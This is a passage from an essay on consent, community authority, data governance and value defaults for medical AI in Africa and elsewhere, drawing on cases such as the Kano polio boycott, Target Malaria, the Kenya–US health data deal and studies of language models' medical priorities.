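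The two sides also disagree about how people actually decide. In one Nigerian study in the review, 78% of participants had talked to someone else about joining, and half of the women had asked their husbands' permission. But in another, *Voluntary participation and comprehension of informed consent in a genetic epidemiological study*, 12 of 17 women interviewed stressed that they made their own decisions, and five said they would join even if their husbands disapproved. In *Preparing for and Executing a Randomised Controlled Trial of Podoconiosis Treatment*, a study of a disease that causes swollen legs, an Ethiopian expert said that women commonly need their husbands' permission, but the women themselves said that both men and women decide after talking to their families. A developer who consulted only the expert might have given husbands a veto that their wives did not recognise.

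Views also differ within countries. Carers in Botswana's capital decided for themselves whether to join a study, while those in a village wanted the researchers to ask a community leader first. In Cameroon, most people favoured a central system of permission, but many of the more educated objected. Yoruba women in Nigeria said that what men called protection limited their freedom.

Supporters of community permission reply that a person can still refuse in private after the chief has agreed, so most of them want both the chief's permission and the individual's consent. This is a good reply where refusing is safe, but privacy does little for a Malawian villager who expects to lose relief goods by refusing.

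*Decolonisation and Self-Regulation as Alternative Paths to Data Science Health Research Governance* (Maduka and Akintola, 2025) argues that researchers who use AI to study huge collections of health records cannot realistically ask every person for permission, so a community's approval may be a workable alternative. This argument is plausible for a million old records but much weaker for treatment, because a chatbot that is already talking to a patient can ask that patient for permission.

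The evidence favours asking both the community and the individual, and checking whether people are free to refuse. It is a warning sign if nobody refuses. If one person in 20 would freely say no, the chance that nobody in a random group of 100 refuses is only about 0.6%. So if a chief brings 100 patients and all of them agree, some are probably unwilling.

### The polio vaccine boycott in northern Nigeria

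In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic, the American drug company Pfizer tested an antibiotic called Trovan on children in Kano, in northern Nigeria. About 100 children received Trovan and another 100 received a standard drug. Five died in the Trovan group and six in the other, so the deaths do not show that Trovan was more dangerous. But families said that nobody had told them their children were part of an experiment, and the hospital's letter of ethical approval was written after the trial. Pfizer said that parents had agreed verbally. In 2009 it settled Kano State's case against it for $75 million without admitting wrongdoing.

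In 2003, when the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria called for a halt to polio vaccination, many people in Kano still remembered the trial. The council's president, a physician named Datti Ahmed, and other leaders claimed that Western countries had contaminated the vaccine with substances that would make girls infertile or give them HIV. The claim was false, but political and religious leaders in Kano, Zamfara and Kaduna states told parents to refuse the vaccine. Kano's boycott lasted the longest, about 11 months.

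Another source of suspicion, besides the Pfizer trial, was that vaccinators kept bringing free polio drops to people's doors while local clinics lacked basic medicines. Some parents wondered why foreigners cared so much about this one disease. A free health chatbot might seem just as odd in a village whose clinic has run out of malaria tablets.

Nigeria recorded 202 polio cases in 2002, 355 in 2003 and 782 in 2004. The virus also spread from northern Nigeria to about 20 countries that had been free of it, and stopping those outbreaks cost more than $500 million. The boycott does not explain every Nigerian case, because many northern children had missed their vaccinations before it began.

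The World Health Organization's critics already distrusted Western-backed institutions, so further reassurance from it would probably not have ended the boycott. Instead, Nigerian officials and Muslim leaders sent their own delegations abroad to see the vaccine tested. Kano agreed to use vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country, and resumed vaccination in July 2004 with the governor's public support.

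Many parents remained suspicious of vaccination, and Nigeria had more than 1,100 polio cases in 2006. In 2009 northern traditional rulers, under the Sultan of Sokoto, Nigeria's most senior Muslim leader, formed a committee to support vaccination. District and village heads helped to plan campaigns and talked to families who had refused. Cases fell from 798 in 2008 to 21 in 2010. A more effective vaccine came into use at about the same time, so the fall was not due to the rulers alone.

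Parents who would not listen to a foreign agency listened to an emir, both when he warned them against the vaccine and when he recommended it. A developer who relies on a leader's endorsement to win patients' trust can lose those patients just as quickly if the leader changes his mind. It is safer to earn some of that trust directly, for example by showing residents what the chatbot gets wrong and who will help them when it does.

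### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research project funded partly by the Gates Foundation, aims to reduce the number of mosquitoes that carry malaria. In Burkina Faso its partner was the Institute of Health Sciences Research, which had worked on the project since 2012. The team wanted to release genetically modified males whose offspring would be mostly male, because male mosquitoes do not bite. These mosquitoes had no gene drive, a modification that spreads itself through a wild population.

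Because mosquitoes fly between houses, a single family cannot opt out of exposure to them. The Target Malaria team therefore sought the agreement of whole villages through years of meetings with residents and their leaders. Target Malaria (2025) reported that the villages at its field sites had agreed. The national biosafety and environmental agencies gave their approval in July 2025, as did an ethics committee.

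The team released the mosquitoes on 11 August in the village of Souroukoudingan. A week later the authorities ordered the team to suspend all activities. They also sealed its facilities and planned to destroy the remaining samples, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025). On 22 August the research ministry ended the project throughout the country. The same ministry supervised the agency that had approved the release six weeks earlier.

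The Coalition for Monitoring Biotechnology Activities, a Burkinabè group that had criticised the release, welcomed the shutdown. In its introduction to the coalition's press release, the African Centre for Biodiversity, an advocacy group based in South Africa, disputes that the villages consented freely and accuses the project of intimidation, false promises and silencing residents. Target Malaria announced the villages' agreement without saying how many people had agreed or refused, so its announcement cannot settle the dispute. A record of the meetings, including the objections, would have been much better evidence.

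National politics probably mattered more than anything that happened in the villages. In *Burkina Faso shuts down Gates-backed malaria research hub* (2025), Adegoke reports that the shutdown followed a campaign by anti-Western activists, who saw the project as a threat to the country's control over its own health. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes the project as the latest organisation to come under pressure from the country's military rulers.

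The villages still had other protection against malaria. Burkina Faso distributed nearly 15 million mosquito nets and expanded vaccination, and its malaria cases fell by 32% in 2025, according to TechNet-21's *Burkina Faso records an exceptional 32% decline in malaria cases in 2025*. A patient halfway through AI-managed treatment would be worse off if a government shut the system down within 11 days of its launch.

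### Whose agreement counts

The simplest rule would require every level of authority to agree, from the ministry to the patient. This protects people, but each additional veto also stops some good projects. If four authorities each independently approve 90% of worthwhile projects, only about 66% go ahead. The rejected projects might include the only source of medical advice for villages without a nurse.

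A better rule gives each authority a say over the effects that fall within its responsibility. Released mosquitoes spread beyond one household, so the whole village has to decide, and neighbouring villages have a claim to be heard. A polio vaccine goes to one child, but refusing it can endanger others, so a government has reason to argue with a chief who blocks it. A chatbot's advice mostly affects the person who asks for it, so a chief has little basis for forbidding it to an adult.

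The state has a different kind of authority, because it can license medical devices, prosecute a developer and close a clinic. An unlicensed system is illegal even if a village is enthusiastic about it. A developer with a ministry's licence still can't assume that the village has agreed, and the licence gives it no right to send staff into people's homes.

The table applies this rule to an autonomous medical AI.

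| Decision | What a local leader may settle | What the leader may not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Whether staff may hold meetings, visit homes or put a tablet in the village hall | Whether a resident may use the service at a clinic or on her own phone |
| Timing | When to launch and hold meetings, avoiding harvests, market days and funerals | When a sick person gets treatment |
| Language | Which languages and local terms to use in public meetings and posters, after speakers of each language have advised | Which language a patient uses with the system |
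| Shared data | Whether researchers may publish figures that identify the village, and what they may study | Who sees a patient's own record |
| Treatment and secrets | Nothing | What a patient chooses, and whom she tells |

The last row matters most in an emergency. *Male involvement in maternal health* describes families in which the male head of the compound consults a soothsayer before a pregnant woman goes to a clinic. A woman who needs emergency care may have to wait for him to finish. An AI that asked for his permission before calling an ambulance would add to the delay, and the woman can ask for his advice herself if she wants it.

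### Mapping authority and asking for permission

Before approaching anyone, a developer needs to find out who has authority over what. The official list of leaders is only a start. Bategereza, Olotu and Kamuya (2022), in *Community-structures that facilitate engagement in health research*, found that researchers in Bagamoyo, Tanzania, worked through village executive officers, hamlet leaders, community health workers and a community advisory board. Interviewees there complained that researchers made false promises and did not report back consistently. A developer could proceed as follows:

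1. List everything the project needs from other people, such as a licence, a room, visits to homes, local words for illnesses and the use of village statistics.
2. Interview about a dozen residents separately, including women, young adults, people from minorities and somebody who has quarrelled with the chief. Ask who could stop the project, who would resent being left out, and where people turn when the chief is the problem.
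3. Write down who has authority over each item. Where groups name different leaders, approach all of them, and don't use the project's money to create a new one.
4. Follow local protocol for the first visit. Keep any gifts modest and customary, and record them.
5. Before the leaders answer, tell them what their agreement will not cover. They will not learn who uses the system or what anyone tells it, and residents who decline will get the same care from the clinic as before.
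6. Hold a public meeting, then separate meetings for people who are likely to keep quiet in front of the leaders.
7. Put the agreement in writing, with an end date, a way to withdraw and a date for reporting the results to residents.
8. Ask someone from outside the village to phone a random sample of residents, including some who declined, and find out whether anyone put pressure on them.

The whole process could take months, as it did at Navrongo. A small pilot in one clinic may need only some of these steps. If the system will keep records of patients across a district, cutting the process short is not worth the time saved, because one angry leader can undo a year of work.

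### When leaders refuse and patients want the service

Suppose Josephine's chief refuses to let the chatbot project into her village. The developer should first find out why. The chief may remember a charity that collected blood and never came back, in which case the developer could offer a firm date for reporting results. He may think, perhaps correctly, that the chatbot will draw people away from the local nurse. Or he may want to protect his brother, who sells medicines in the market. If other residents support his objection when asked in private, the developer should treat it as evidence of what the community wants.

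If local leaders continue to refuse permission, the project should keep its staff, tablets and posters out of the village. It can ask a higher chief or the district health office to mediate, but it should not pay a rival leader to say yes. Researchers who planned to collect data in the village should find another site.

Josephine should still be able to use the chatbot at the clinic in town or on her own phone, if the service is legal there. Her chief may object that this bypasses him. That objection has some force if the developer is quietly advertising to his villagers, but much less if she looked for help herself. Turning her away would give the chief control over her treatment that she never agreed to give him.

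Using the service could still put a woman at risk, because a chief who controls relief goods might punish her for it. The service should therefore not reveal to him that she has called, list its users by village, or send her text messages that others could read. It should also warn her that people who handle her phone may find out she has used it.

A ban by the government is different, because the developer has to obey it and Josephine could lose her care overnight. Before launch, the developer should agree with the ministry on a period for handing patients over to clinics. It should also give each patient a paper summary of her diagnosis, medicines and next appointment, which she would still have if the ministry broke the agreement.

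## Obtaining each patient's consent to care and to the use of data

A chief can let a project's staff into Josephine's village, but only Josephine can consent to a machine assessing her and keeping what she tells it. Individual consent is a patient's own informed and voluntary agreement, so she has to know what she is accepting and be free to refuse it. A single "I agree" button rarely achieves this, because it covers several things and she may want to accept some and refuse others.

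### What a patient is asked to accept

| What the patient accepts | What she needs to know | Can it share a question with something else? |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Its benefits, risks and alternatives, including no treatment | No |
| Assessment by a machine | That no clinician approves each step, that the system cannot examine her, and how to reach a person | Yes, with the record-keeping that the assessment needs |
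| Storage and export of data | Who can read her record, for how long, and in which country | Only the part that her care needs |
| Training on her data | That a company may build products from her record, and cannot easily remove it from a finished model | No |
| Later changes to the model | Which changes will bring a new question | Routine updates can; a new use of her data or less human checking cannot |

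One question can cover both consent to care and consent to a use of data if the system could not care for the patient without that use. A chatbot cannot advise a patient without hearing her symptoms, so one question can cover both. If the model runs on a foreign server, advising her also means sending her words abroad, and the developer should say so in the same question. Her care would be the same if nobody kept a copy of her words abroad or trained a model on them, so those uses need separate questions.

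Suppose 100 patients want a chatbot's advice and 40 of them don't want the company to train on their records. If the company asks for consent to the advice and the training in a single question, and 30 of the 40 accept because they are ill, it will record 90 patients as agreeing to training, a third of them unwillingly.

Developers can object that asking for consent to data use separately from consent to care leaves them with less data, and that the patients who refuse may differ from the rest. If most patients with HIV say no, the next model may give worse advice about HIV. A developer can reduce this problem by asking again once patients are well, or by paying volunteers to record practice consultations. If the developer takes the data without consent, patients who learn of it may start to hide things from the chatbot.

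Consent is hardest to obtain for later changes to the AI, because nobody can give informed consent to a model that does not exist yet. Correcting a wrong dose should not wait for thousands of patients to consent. But a patient who agreed to use a chatbot whose advice a nurse checks has not agreed to use it without that check. In an emergency, staff may have to treat an unconscious patient without asking, but they can still wait for her answer before using her data for anything other than her treatment.

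### The HPV vaccine project in India

In 2009 PATH, a global health non-profit based in Seattle, began a project in the Indian states of Andhra Pradesh and Gujarat. It offered girls aged 10 to 14 a vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. The Gates Foundation paid for the project, and PATH ran it with the Indian Council of Medical Research and the two state governments. More than 20,000 girls received the vaccine.

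Many of the girls in Andhra Pradesh lived in school hostels, away from their parents, and officials there had told head teachers they could sign the consent forms. In 2013, the Indian parliament's standing committee on health reported that, of 9,543 forms from Andhra Pradesh, hostel wardens had signed 2,763 (29%) and 1,948 carried thumbprints. The committee accused PATH of violating the girls' rights and of serving the vaccine manufacturers' commercial interests.

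PATH strongly disagreed with the committee's findings and its tone. It said the project was a demonstration of how to deliver licensed vaccines, not a clinical trial, and that the Indian authorities had approved it. The national government had suspended the project in 2010 after seven vaccinated girls died, but an official inquiry concluded that the vaccine had probably not caused the deaths, which included one from drowning and one from a snakebite.

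The committee's case is weaker on the thumbprints, since a parent who can't write can still understand an explanation and agree to it. The wardens' signatures are more troubling, because a warden's signature on a consent form doesn't show what the girl's parents wanted. PATH's distinction between research and delivery is partly persuasive, since many countries vaccinate schoolchildren without requiring each parent to sign, but PATH's project did use consent forms. The dispute probably damaged trust in a vaccine that protects against the disease Josephine has.

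In a chatbot project, a community health worker with one tablet and 40 people waiting may tap "I agree" for all of them. Vota (2026), in *Compute Reality of Artificial Intelligence in Global Health LMICs*, warns that data protection laws protect nobody if busy clinics reduce consent to a tap. For each answer, the system should record who gave it and, if that was not the patient, what gave that person the right to answer.

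### Consent in the two Penda studies

Penda Health in Nairobi also asked different things of its patients in research than in ordinary care. In the randomised trial, research assistants obtained written consent from patients before the consultation. For patients aged 12 to 18, both the patient and a guardian had to agree. Agweyu and colleagues report that 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined.

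Korom and colleagues did not ask patients for separate consent to the earlier quality-improvement study. They relied on Penda's general consent form, which covers follow-up calls and research on records without patient identifiers. The ethics committee accepted this because the study used routine records and did not change the care patients would have received during the rollout. Patients had agreed to the form in 40,745 of 52,409 eligible visits (78%) and could withdraw their data until 15 days after the study ended.

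Only 3% of patients refused the trial, while 22% of visits had no agreement to the general form. Neither figure measures how patients felt about AI, and the difference doesn't show that they liked the trial better. The trial had already excluded people unwilling to take follow-up calls, and some patients may find it harder to refuse a research assistant than to leave a form unsigned.

Refusing consent also did less than a patient might expect. It kept her records out of the analysis but would not by itself have switched off the AI tool, because Penda had assigned the tool to clinicians. In the quality-improvement study, the AI also checked the notes of clinicians in the comparison group, who never saw its alerts. The form did not ask patients whether they would let an AI read about their illness.

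### Whether routine use needs disclosure

Patients in the trial never saw the AI's screen, and a clinic that adopts such a tool permanently has to decide whether to tell patients about it. One argument against telling them is that clinicians don't mention every textbook or dose calculator they use, and the clinician still makes the decision and is responsible for it. A warning about AI might also frighten some patients away from a check that catches mistakes.

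Unlike a textbook, a medical AI tool receives a description of the patient. Removing her name helps, but she may still care which company handles the rest of her information. Patients who discover the tool later may also wonder what else the clinic kept from them. The clinician can avoid most of these problems by telling each patient, "A computer program checks my notes for mistakes, and I decide what to do." A poster in the waiting room is not enough for patients who can't read.

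For decision support, this notice and an honest answer to any questions are probably enough, as long as the data serve only the patient's care. An autonomous system needs her agreement before it begins. Knowing that no clinician will check the advice might lead her, for example, to seek a second opinion before starting a strong medicine. A chatbot with a warm human voice should therefore tell her that it is a machine, even if she doesn't ask.

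### Rapid ethical assessment in Cameroon

How to ask for consent depends on the place, and a developer can find out fairly cheaply through a rapid ethical assessment. This is a short round of interviews and group discussions, held before recruitment begins, about how local people understand consent and who they think should give it. *Perceptions of consent, permission structures and approaches to the community* (Kengne-Ouafo, Nji and colleagues, 2014) describes one carried out in north-west Cameroon before a genetic study of podoconiosis, a disease that causes swollen legs.

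Between February and April 2012, the team interviewed 72 people, including health workers, farmers and local leaders. It also held 11 group discussions with 107 residents, in English and Pidgin, separating men from women and younger from older adults. The team adapted its questions from earlier assessments in The Gambia and Ethiopia, and stopped recruiting when it heard no new themes. Because many residents could not read well, the team asked for consent aloud and recorded the answers.

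In most of the communities, people were comfortable signing forms because they already signed documents in their local credit associations. People in one part of Ethiopia had disliked signed forms, so a single rule for "rural Africa" would have failed in one of the two places. Several residents wanted an expert to read the form aloud and explain it, and they wanted to keep a copy afterwards so that relatives who could read could discuss it with them.

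Residents asked about the research's purpose and benefits but did not mention its risks. A developer who answers only the questions people ask would leave out the risks. One health worker said about 97% of people take part after he explains a programme through the traditional council. Kengne-Ouafo and colleagues worry that he saw his job as getting people to join rather than helping them decide. About 97% of eligible patients also agreed to join the Penda trial, so a high rate alone doesn't show whether people were pressured or chose freely.

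Many people, including women, said the male head of the family should give consent. Their usual reason was that he would be held responsible if something went wrong. But some women said they could argue with him or decide for themselves, and young adults of both sexes said they were old enough to choose. A single meeting with the family heads would probably have missed these objections.

Only 14 of the 72 people interviewed for the assessment were women, partly because the team came at the busiest time of the farming year. Interviewees may also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. An assessment for a health chatbot should avoid planting season and ask specifically about talking to one, since someone willing to give blood for a study may not want to describe her symptoms to a chatbot.

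### Spoken consent for people who do not read

Using what it learns, a project can write a spoken procedure. For Josephine, it might go like this:

1. **Language.** Ask which language she prefers for talking about illness. Beforehand, have several speakers of that language explain the script in their own words, to catch terms that mean something else locally.
2. **Privacy.** Speak to her alone first, and ask whether she wants anyone to join her.
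3. **A trusted witness.** Let her choose someone who does not work for the project and has no power over her. If there is a written form, the witness should be able to read it and confirm that it matches what she heard. The witness does not need to hear her diagnosis.
4. **Explanation.** Tell her what the machine does, what it gets wrong, who will check its advice and where her words will go. Describe the risks even if she does not ask.
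5. **Explaining back.** Ask her to describe in her own words what will happen if she says yes, and what will happen if she says no. If she has misunderstood, explain it differently and ask again.
6. **Separate answers.** Ask about the assessment, then about any uses of her data that her care does not need. Treat silence as a no.
7. **Record.** Write down or record her answers, with her permission. Give her a number to call if she changes her mind, unless carrying it would put her at risk.

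Having patients explain the information back matters because people often say "yes" when asked if they understand. Yes-or-no quizzes are not much better, since someone guessing has a one-in-eight chance of getting three questions right. In a 2004 review of attempts to improve understanding of research studies, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel found that extra conversation with a person seemed to work best, while videos and redesigned forms had limited success.

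Those trials came long before LLMs, and a chatbot that can talk for as long as the patient likes may do better than a video. It could ask Josephine in her own language, even at midnight, to explain what she is agreeing to. But a developer should not let the chatbot alone judge whether she has understood. Local speakers could listen to a random sample of recordings from consenting patients and check whether the chatbot accepted wrong explanations.

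A patient who refuses must get the same nurse, medicines and place in the queue as she would if she agreed. Gifts of phone credit should not depend on her answer. The project can check this by comparing waiting times and treatment for patients who agreed and patients who refused.

Some places have no nurse to offer instead of the software. In the refugee camps in Chad that had no radiologists, a patient who refused software would have had no other way to get her X-ray read. Staff should say this openly and not pretend that she has a good alternative. Her limited choice about treatment is a reason to be stricter about consent to the use of her data. She can still refuse to let her data be exported or used for training without losing any care, unless the developer makes care conditional on her agreeing.

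### Shared phones and spouses who expect to decide

Consent given on a shared phone may not come from the patient. If Josephine's grandson reads her messages, he may also answer them, and his own cough could be recorded as hers. The chatbot should ask who is speaking at the start of each conversation, keep a separate record for each person, and ask whether it is a good time to talk privately.

A spoken code or PIN protects a patient only if nobody can force her to reveal it. Messages should come from a sender with a neutral name and contain nothing about her illness. She should also be able to decline messages and collect her results at the clinic. A hidden app could put her in more danger if a violent husband finds it and takes it as proof that she is keeping secrets from him. Staff should ask her which option is safest, because she knows her household better than they do.

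A husband may also expect to decide for his wife. She may want his advice, want him to choose for her, or be afraid to choose without him, and these can look the same when he is in the room. A health worker can ask her alone how she would like to decide. If she freely chooses to follow his decision, that still counts as her choice, and she can take it back later.

The Cameroon interviews suggest a way to reduce conflict when a family head wants to give consent because he will have to answer for any harm. The project can name someone else who will answer for it. With his wife's agreement, it can tell him whom to call and who will pay if the treatment injures her. This addresses his responsibility without giving him a say in her decision. It will not satisfy a man who simply wants control, and staff should not tell him that she has used the service.

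### Collective claims over data

Josephine can consent to the use of her own record, but the Havasupai dispute showed that research on some people's data can harm their whole community. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address this for Indigenous peoples. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles hold that a people should benefit from data about them and have a say in how others use it, and that those who use the data should be accountable for the effects.

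The principles complement an earlier set called FAIR, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR makes data easier to share but does not address who benefits or who may refuse. A developer could follow both sets by sharing records from a district only for uses that a local data committee has approved, and by giving the district's clinics the resulting model free.

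Collective authority is easier to apply where a people has a recognised body that can speak for it, such as the San Council, than in a crowded district of Nairobi, which may have no such body. A group's claim can also conflict with a member's wishes, for example if Josephine wants cancer researchers to have her record and a council objects. Neither should be able to consent for the other. A reasonable compromise is to let her share the record in a form that does not identify her community, because the council should have a say only over findings that identify it.

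### The health agreement between Kenya and the United States

The dispute over Kenya's health data began with an agreement that Kenya and the United States signed on 4 December 2025. The United States promised $1.6 billion over five years and Kenya $850 million. *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement* (Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula, 2025) explains that Kenya would supply aggregated data from its national digital health systems and withhold information about individuals "to the maximum extent practical", which leaves room for exceptions.

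People involved disagree about who owns the data. Senator Okiya Omtatah, who challenged the agreement in court, said that health data belong to each individual, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *Omtatah Breaks Silence After Court Ruled on His Petition* (2025). Kenya's health minister, Aden Duale, called them "a national strategic asset" in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025). The agreement gives Kenya sole ownership, but Maleche and colleagues doubt that ownership means much if Kenya can't check how the United States uses the data or make it delete them.

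Lawyers also read the limits on reuse differently. Maleche and colleagues say the agreement expressly bars uses beyond its stated purposes, although those purposes are so broad that Kenya would struggle to monitor them. Munga and Mosero (2026), in *Kenya’s Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, say the agreement contains no binding restrictions on secondary use and worry that the data could be used to train AI models. Both accounts imply that Kenya would depend heavily on American goodwill.

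Both governments say the shared data will not identify anyone, but removing names may not be enough. Suppose a table lists patients by district, sex, age and illness, and Josephine, who is 62 and has cervical cancer, lives in a district with 100 women her age. If one in 500 women of that age has the disease, there is about an 82% chance that none of the other 99 has it. Anyone who knew that the table included a woman of 62 with cervical cancer could probably work out that it was her. Broader age bands and a rule against publishing small counts would reduce the risk.

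The High Court first suspended the transfer of sensitive health data, then halted the whole agreement on 19 December 2025, according to JURIST's *Kenya dispatch* (2025). The Court of Appeal lifted the second order in May 2026 and gave its reasons in October. It ruled that people who depend on the programme for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment could die if the suspension continued, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. The government may therefore carry out the agreement while its appeal is pending. The judges did not decide whether the agreement is constitutional or violates privacy, and they noted that there also appeared to be orders in a separate case. The privacy case was still under way on 25 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026).

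The agreement ties treatment to data sharing for a whole country. The High Court's first order separated the two by stopping only the data transfers. When the court later suspended the whole agreement, keeping the data in Kenya also put patients' treatment at risk. Other countries have faced the same choice. Uganda agreed to give the United States access to nine health data systems for seven years (Lerner and Barry-Jester, 2026, *Digital Colonialism*), while Zimbabwe rejected its deal over data sharing. American officials reasonably want some data to track outbreaks and check what their money achieves, but totals for each district might often be enough.

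Fear about data can also keep people away from care. The Kenyan activist Nelson Amenya told Spillebeen (*Datakolonialisme*, 2026) that many people refused to give information to community health workers after the plans leaked. This is one campaigner's account, and he gave no number. A chatbot that relies on patients to describe their symptoms would be especially vulnerable to such a loss of trust.

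A developer in Kenya also can't rely on a patient's consent alone. Munga and Mosero explain that the Digital Health Act requires health data to stay on servers in the country, with exceptions such as for patients who travel abroad for treatment. A chatbot that runs on an American server may therefore need a different design, even if every patient agrees to have their data sent abroad. Vota recommends that contracts let governments take their data when they leave a supplier, and bar the supplier from training outside models on health data without explicit consent. The health ministry should settle these terms before the first patient uses the system, while it can still choose another supplier.

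## Setting the system's goals and defaults without paternalism

Josephine can consent to a system and still get advice that would suit someone else better. When two treatments are medically reasonable, the system has to favour one or find out which she prefers. Language models tend to favour some options before a developer gives them any instructions, so the developer should start by measuring those tendencies.

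### The priorities models already show

Medical ethicists often describe hard choices with four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (being fair to everyone who needs care). These principles often conflict, and there is no agreed ranking of them. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) inferred how 12 language models weigh the principles in practice. They prepared 50 cases with two defensible options each, such as holding a psychiatric patient in hospital by force or letting the patient leave. Each model answered every case ten times, and 25 American doctors answered each case once.

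The researchers labelled each option by whether it promotes a principle (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). They then fitted a formula much like the one for privacy and travel time in a choice experiment:

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = a × A + b × B + n × N + j × J

P is the share of answers that choose the first option. A is the first option's autonomy label minus the second option's, and B, N and J are the same differences for the other three principles. The coefficients a, b, n and j show how much each principle seems to count. The researchers converted them into percentages that add up to 100.

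The doctors as a group gave autonomy a share of 44%. Eight of the 12 models fell within the normal range for individual doctors, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave autonomy only 6–13%. The difference in practice would be smaller than these shares suggest, but still big for a patient who wants to go home. Suppose one option promotes autonomy and violates nonmaleficence, the other does the reverse, and the other three principles have equal shares. By the researchers' conversion, a 44% share then means choosing the autonomy option about 61% of the time, and a 10% share means choosing it about 36% of the time.

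The doctors often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The typical model, by contrast, gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Chandak and colleagues worry that a single model advising everyone would apply the same priorities each time, whereas patients can now seek a second opinion from a doctor who thinks differently.

Varying the model's answers helps patients only if the variation depends on what each patient wants, so random variation would not solve this. If 55% of patients want treatment A and 45% want B, a system that always recommends A suits 55% of them. A system that recommends A to a random 55% and B to the rest suits only about 51% (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45).

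*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether models change their advice when patients say what they want. Basu gave four models one cancer case and one heart case, and added statements such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". Each model rated the aggressiveness of its own recommendation from 1 to 5. With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0.

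All four models acknowledged the patient's preferences every time, but their ratings moved by only about 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. That is 13–27% of the largest possible shift, although the paper also reports 3–7%, which contradicts its own index. Gemini's ratings moved in the expected direction in 63% of the relevant tests, and DeepSeek-R1's in all of them. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering did not make it more responsive.

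A small shift in the advice is not always a fault. The heart patient had chest discomfort, and a dislike of side effects is no reason to skip a test for a heart attack. The study had only two cases and relied on the models' own ratings, so it can't show how much the advice should have changed. But it does give good reason not to trust a chatbot's claim that it has considered a patient's wishes.

A model's priorities may also depend on who seems to be in charge. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 cases about rare diseases. When autonomy was one of the values at stake, the odds that GPT models chose it were 5.7 times as high when an individual made the decision as when a committee did. The researchers call this "authority bias". However, they did not change only the decision-maker in the same case. Committees mostly appeared in dilemmas about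 sharing scarce resources, so the models may have been responding to the dilemma instead. A developer can test this by changing only "the ethics committee" to "the patient" in a case.

### When advice differs from local opinion

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, compared three language models' advice with survey answers from ten countries. The ten dilemmas included arranged marriage and caring for ageing parents, and two were medical. Two other models scored 840 responses on a scale from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers, perhaps because the models had learned an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded.

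The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The study scores attitudes to divorce at exactly 1.00 in Nigeria and exactly 5.00 in Japan. A national average could reach the end of a scale only if everybody gave the same extreme answer, so the study probably rescaled the averages to put the lowest country at 1 and the highest at 5. It also uses views on divorce to stand for views on arranged marriage, which are not the same thing.

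Advice can also differ from average opinion and still be good. In one of the medical dilemmas, a person has had severe anxiety for almost a year, and a doctor has recommended a therapist. The family objects that seeking help would bring shame. The person wants to go, and encouraging them counts as individualist. Tuning the model to match the national survey might teach it to talk this person out of treatment.

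All these studies rely on vignettes, short written cases that give the model the facts and usually the patient's wishes. A system in a clinic would have to learn both from a patient who may be frightened or have a relative listening. Vignettes rule out many good solutions, such as waiting a day or asking a nurse, and cannot show whether a patient later regrets the choice. The results also depend on how researchers label the options. When other doctors relabelled the cases used by Chandak and colleagues, the top priority changed for six of the 12 models. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so a developer should repeat such tests on the version it plans to use.

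### Two ways to impose values

A developer can impose the designers' values on Josephine, for example by ranking her treatments by years of life. It can also impose the values it assumes her community holds, for example by telling her son the news first. Trying to avoid one error can lead to the other. For example, a team worried about exporting American individualism might instruct its model that "families here decide".

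Descriptions of a culture make it easy to assume what a patient wants. Stanford University's teaching page *Delivery of Care* states that Koreans often believe only the family should hear a terminal diagnosis. A thoughtful doctor would treat this as a reason to ask the patient, but a model with that sentence in its instructions might act on it without asking. Doctors also misjudge their own patients. In a survey reported in *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care*, 13.6% of doctors thought their patients would rather leave a cancer diagnosis to the family, but only one patient (0.3%) wanted this.

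Both errors can lead to paternalism, which philosophers divide into soft and hard forms. Soft paternalism interferes with a choice only if the person is misinformed or under pressure, as when a chatbot checks that Josephine knows a herbal tea will not shrink her tumour. Hard paternalism overrides a choice that she understands and has made freely. Soft paternalism is much easier to defend, but a designer may start to treat every unwelcome choice as a misunderstanding. The system should therefore explain the risk, check that she has understood, and then accept her answer.

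Defaults can be paternalistic without forbidding anything. If a chatbot always lists the capital's hospital first, many tired patients will choose it. Some option has to come first, so developers can't avoid this influence, but they can tell patients why an option is at the top and make the others just as easy to choose.

### Individual, relational and family-centred decisions

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for individual autonomy in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that people usually know their own circumstances best and care most about how their lives go, so others may restrain a competent adult only to prevent harm to someone else. Applied to medicine, his argument implies that Josephine should make the decision, because she will endure the treatment and may die of the disease.

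Advocates of relational autonomy accept that people should direct their own lives, but stress that nobody learns to do so alone. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, collects feminist arguments for this view. Josephine may work out what she wants by talking to her sister, so a chatbot that insists on a private decision could leave her less able to make one. Relationships can also damage autonomy, as when a woman has learned never to contradict her husband. Advocates therefore judge relatives' involvement by whether it helps the person to think.

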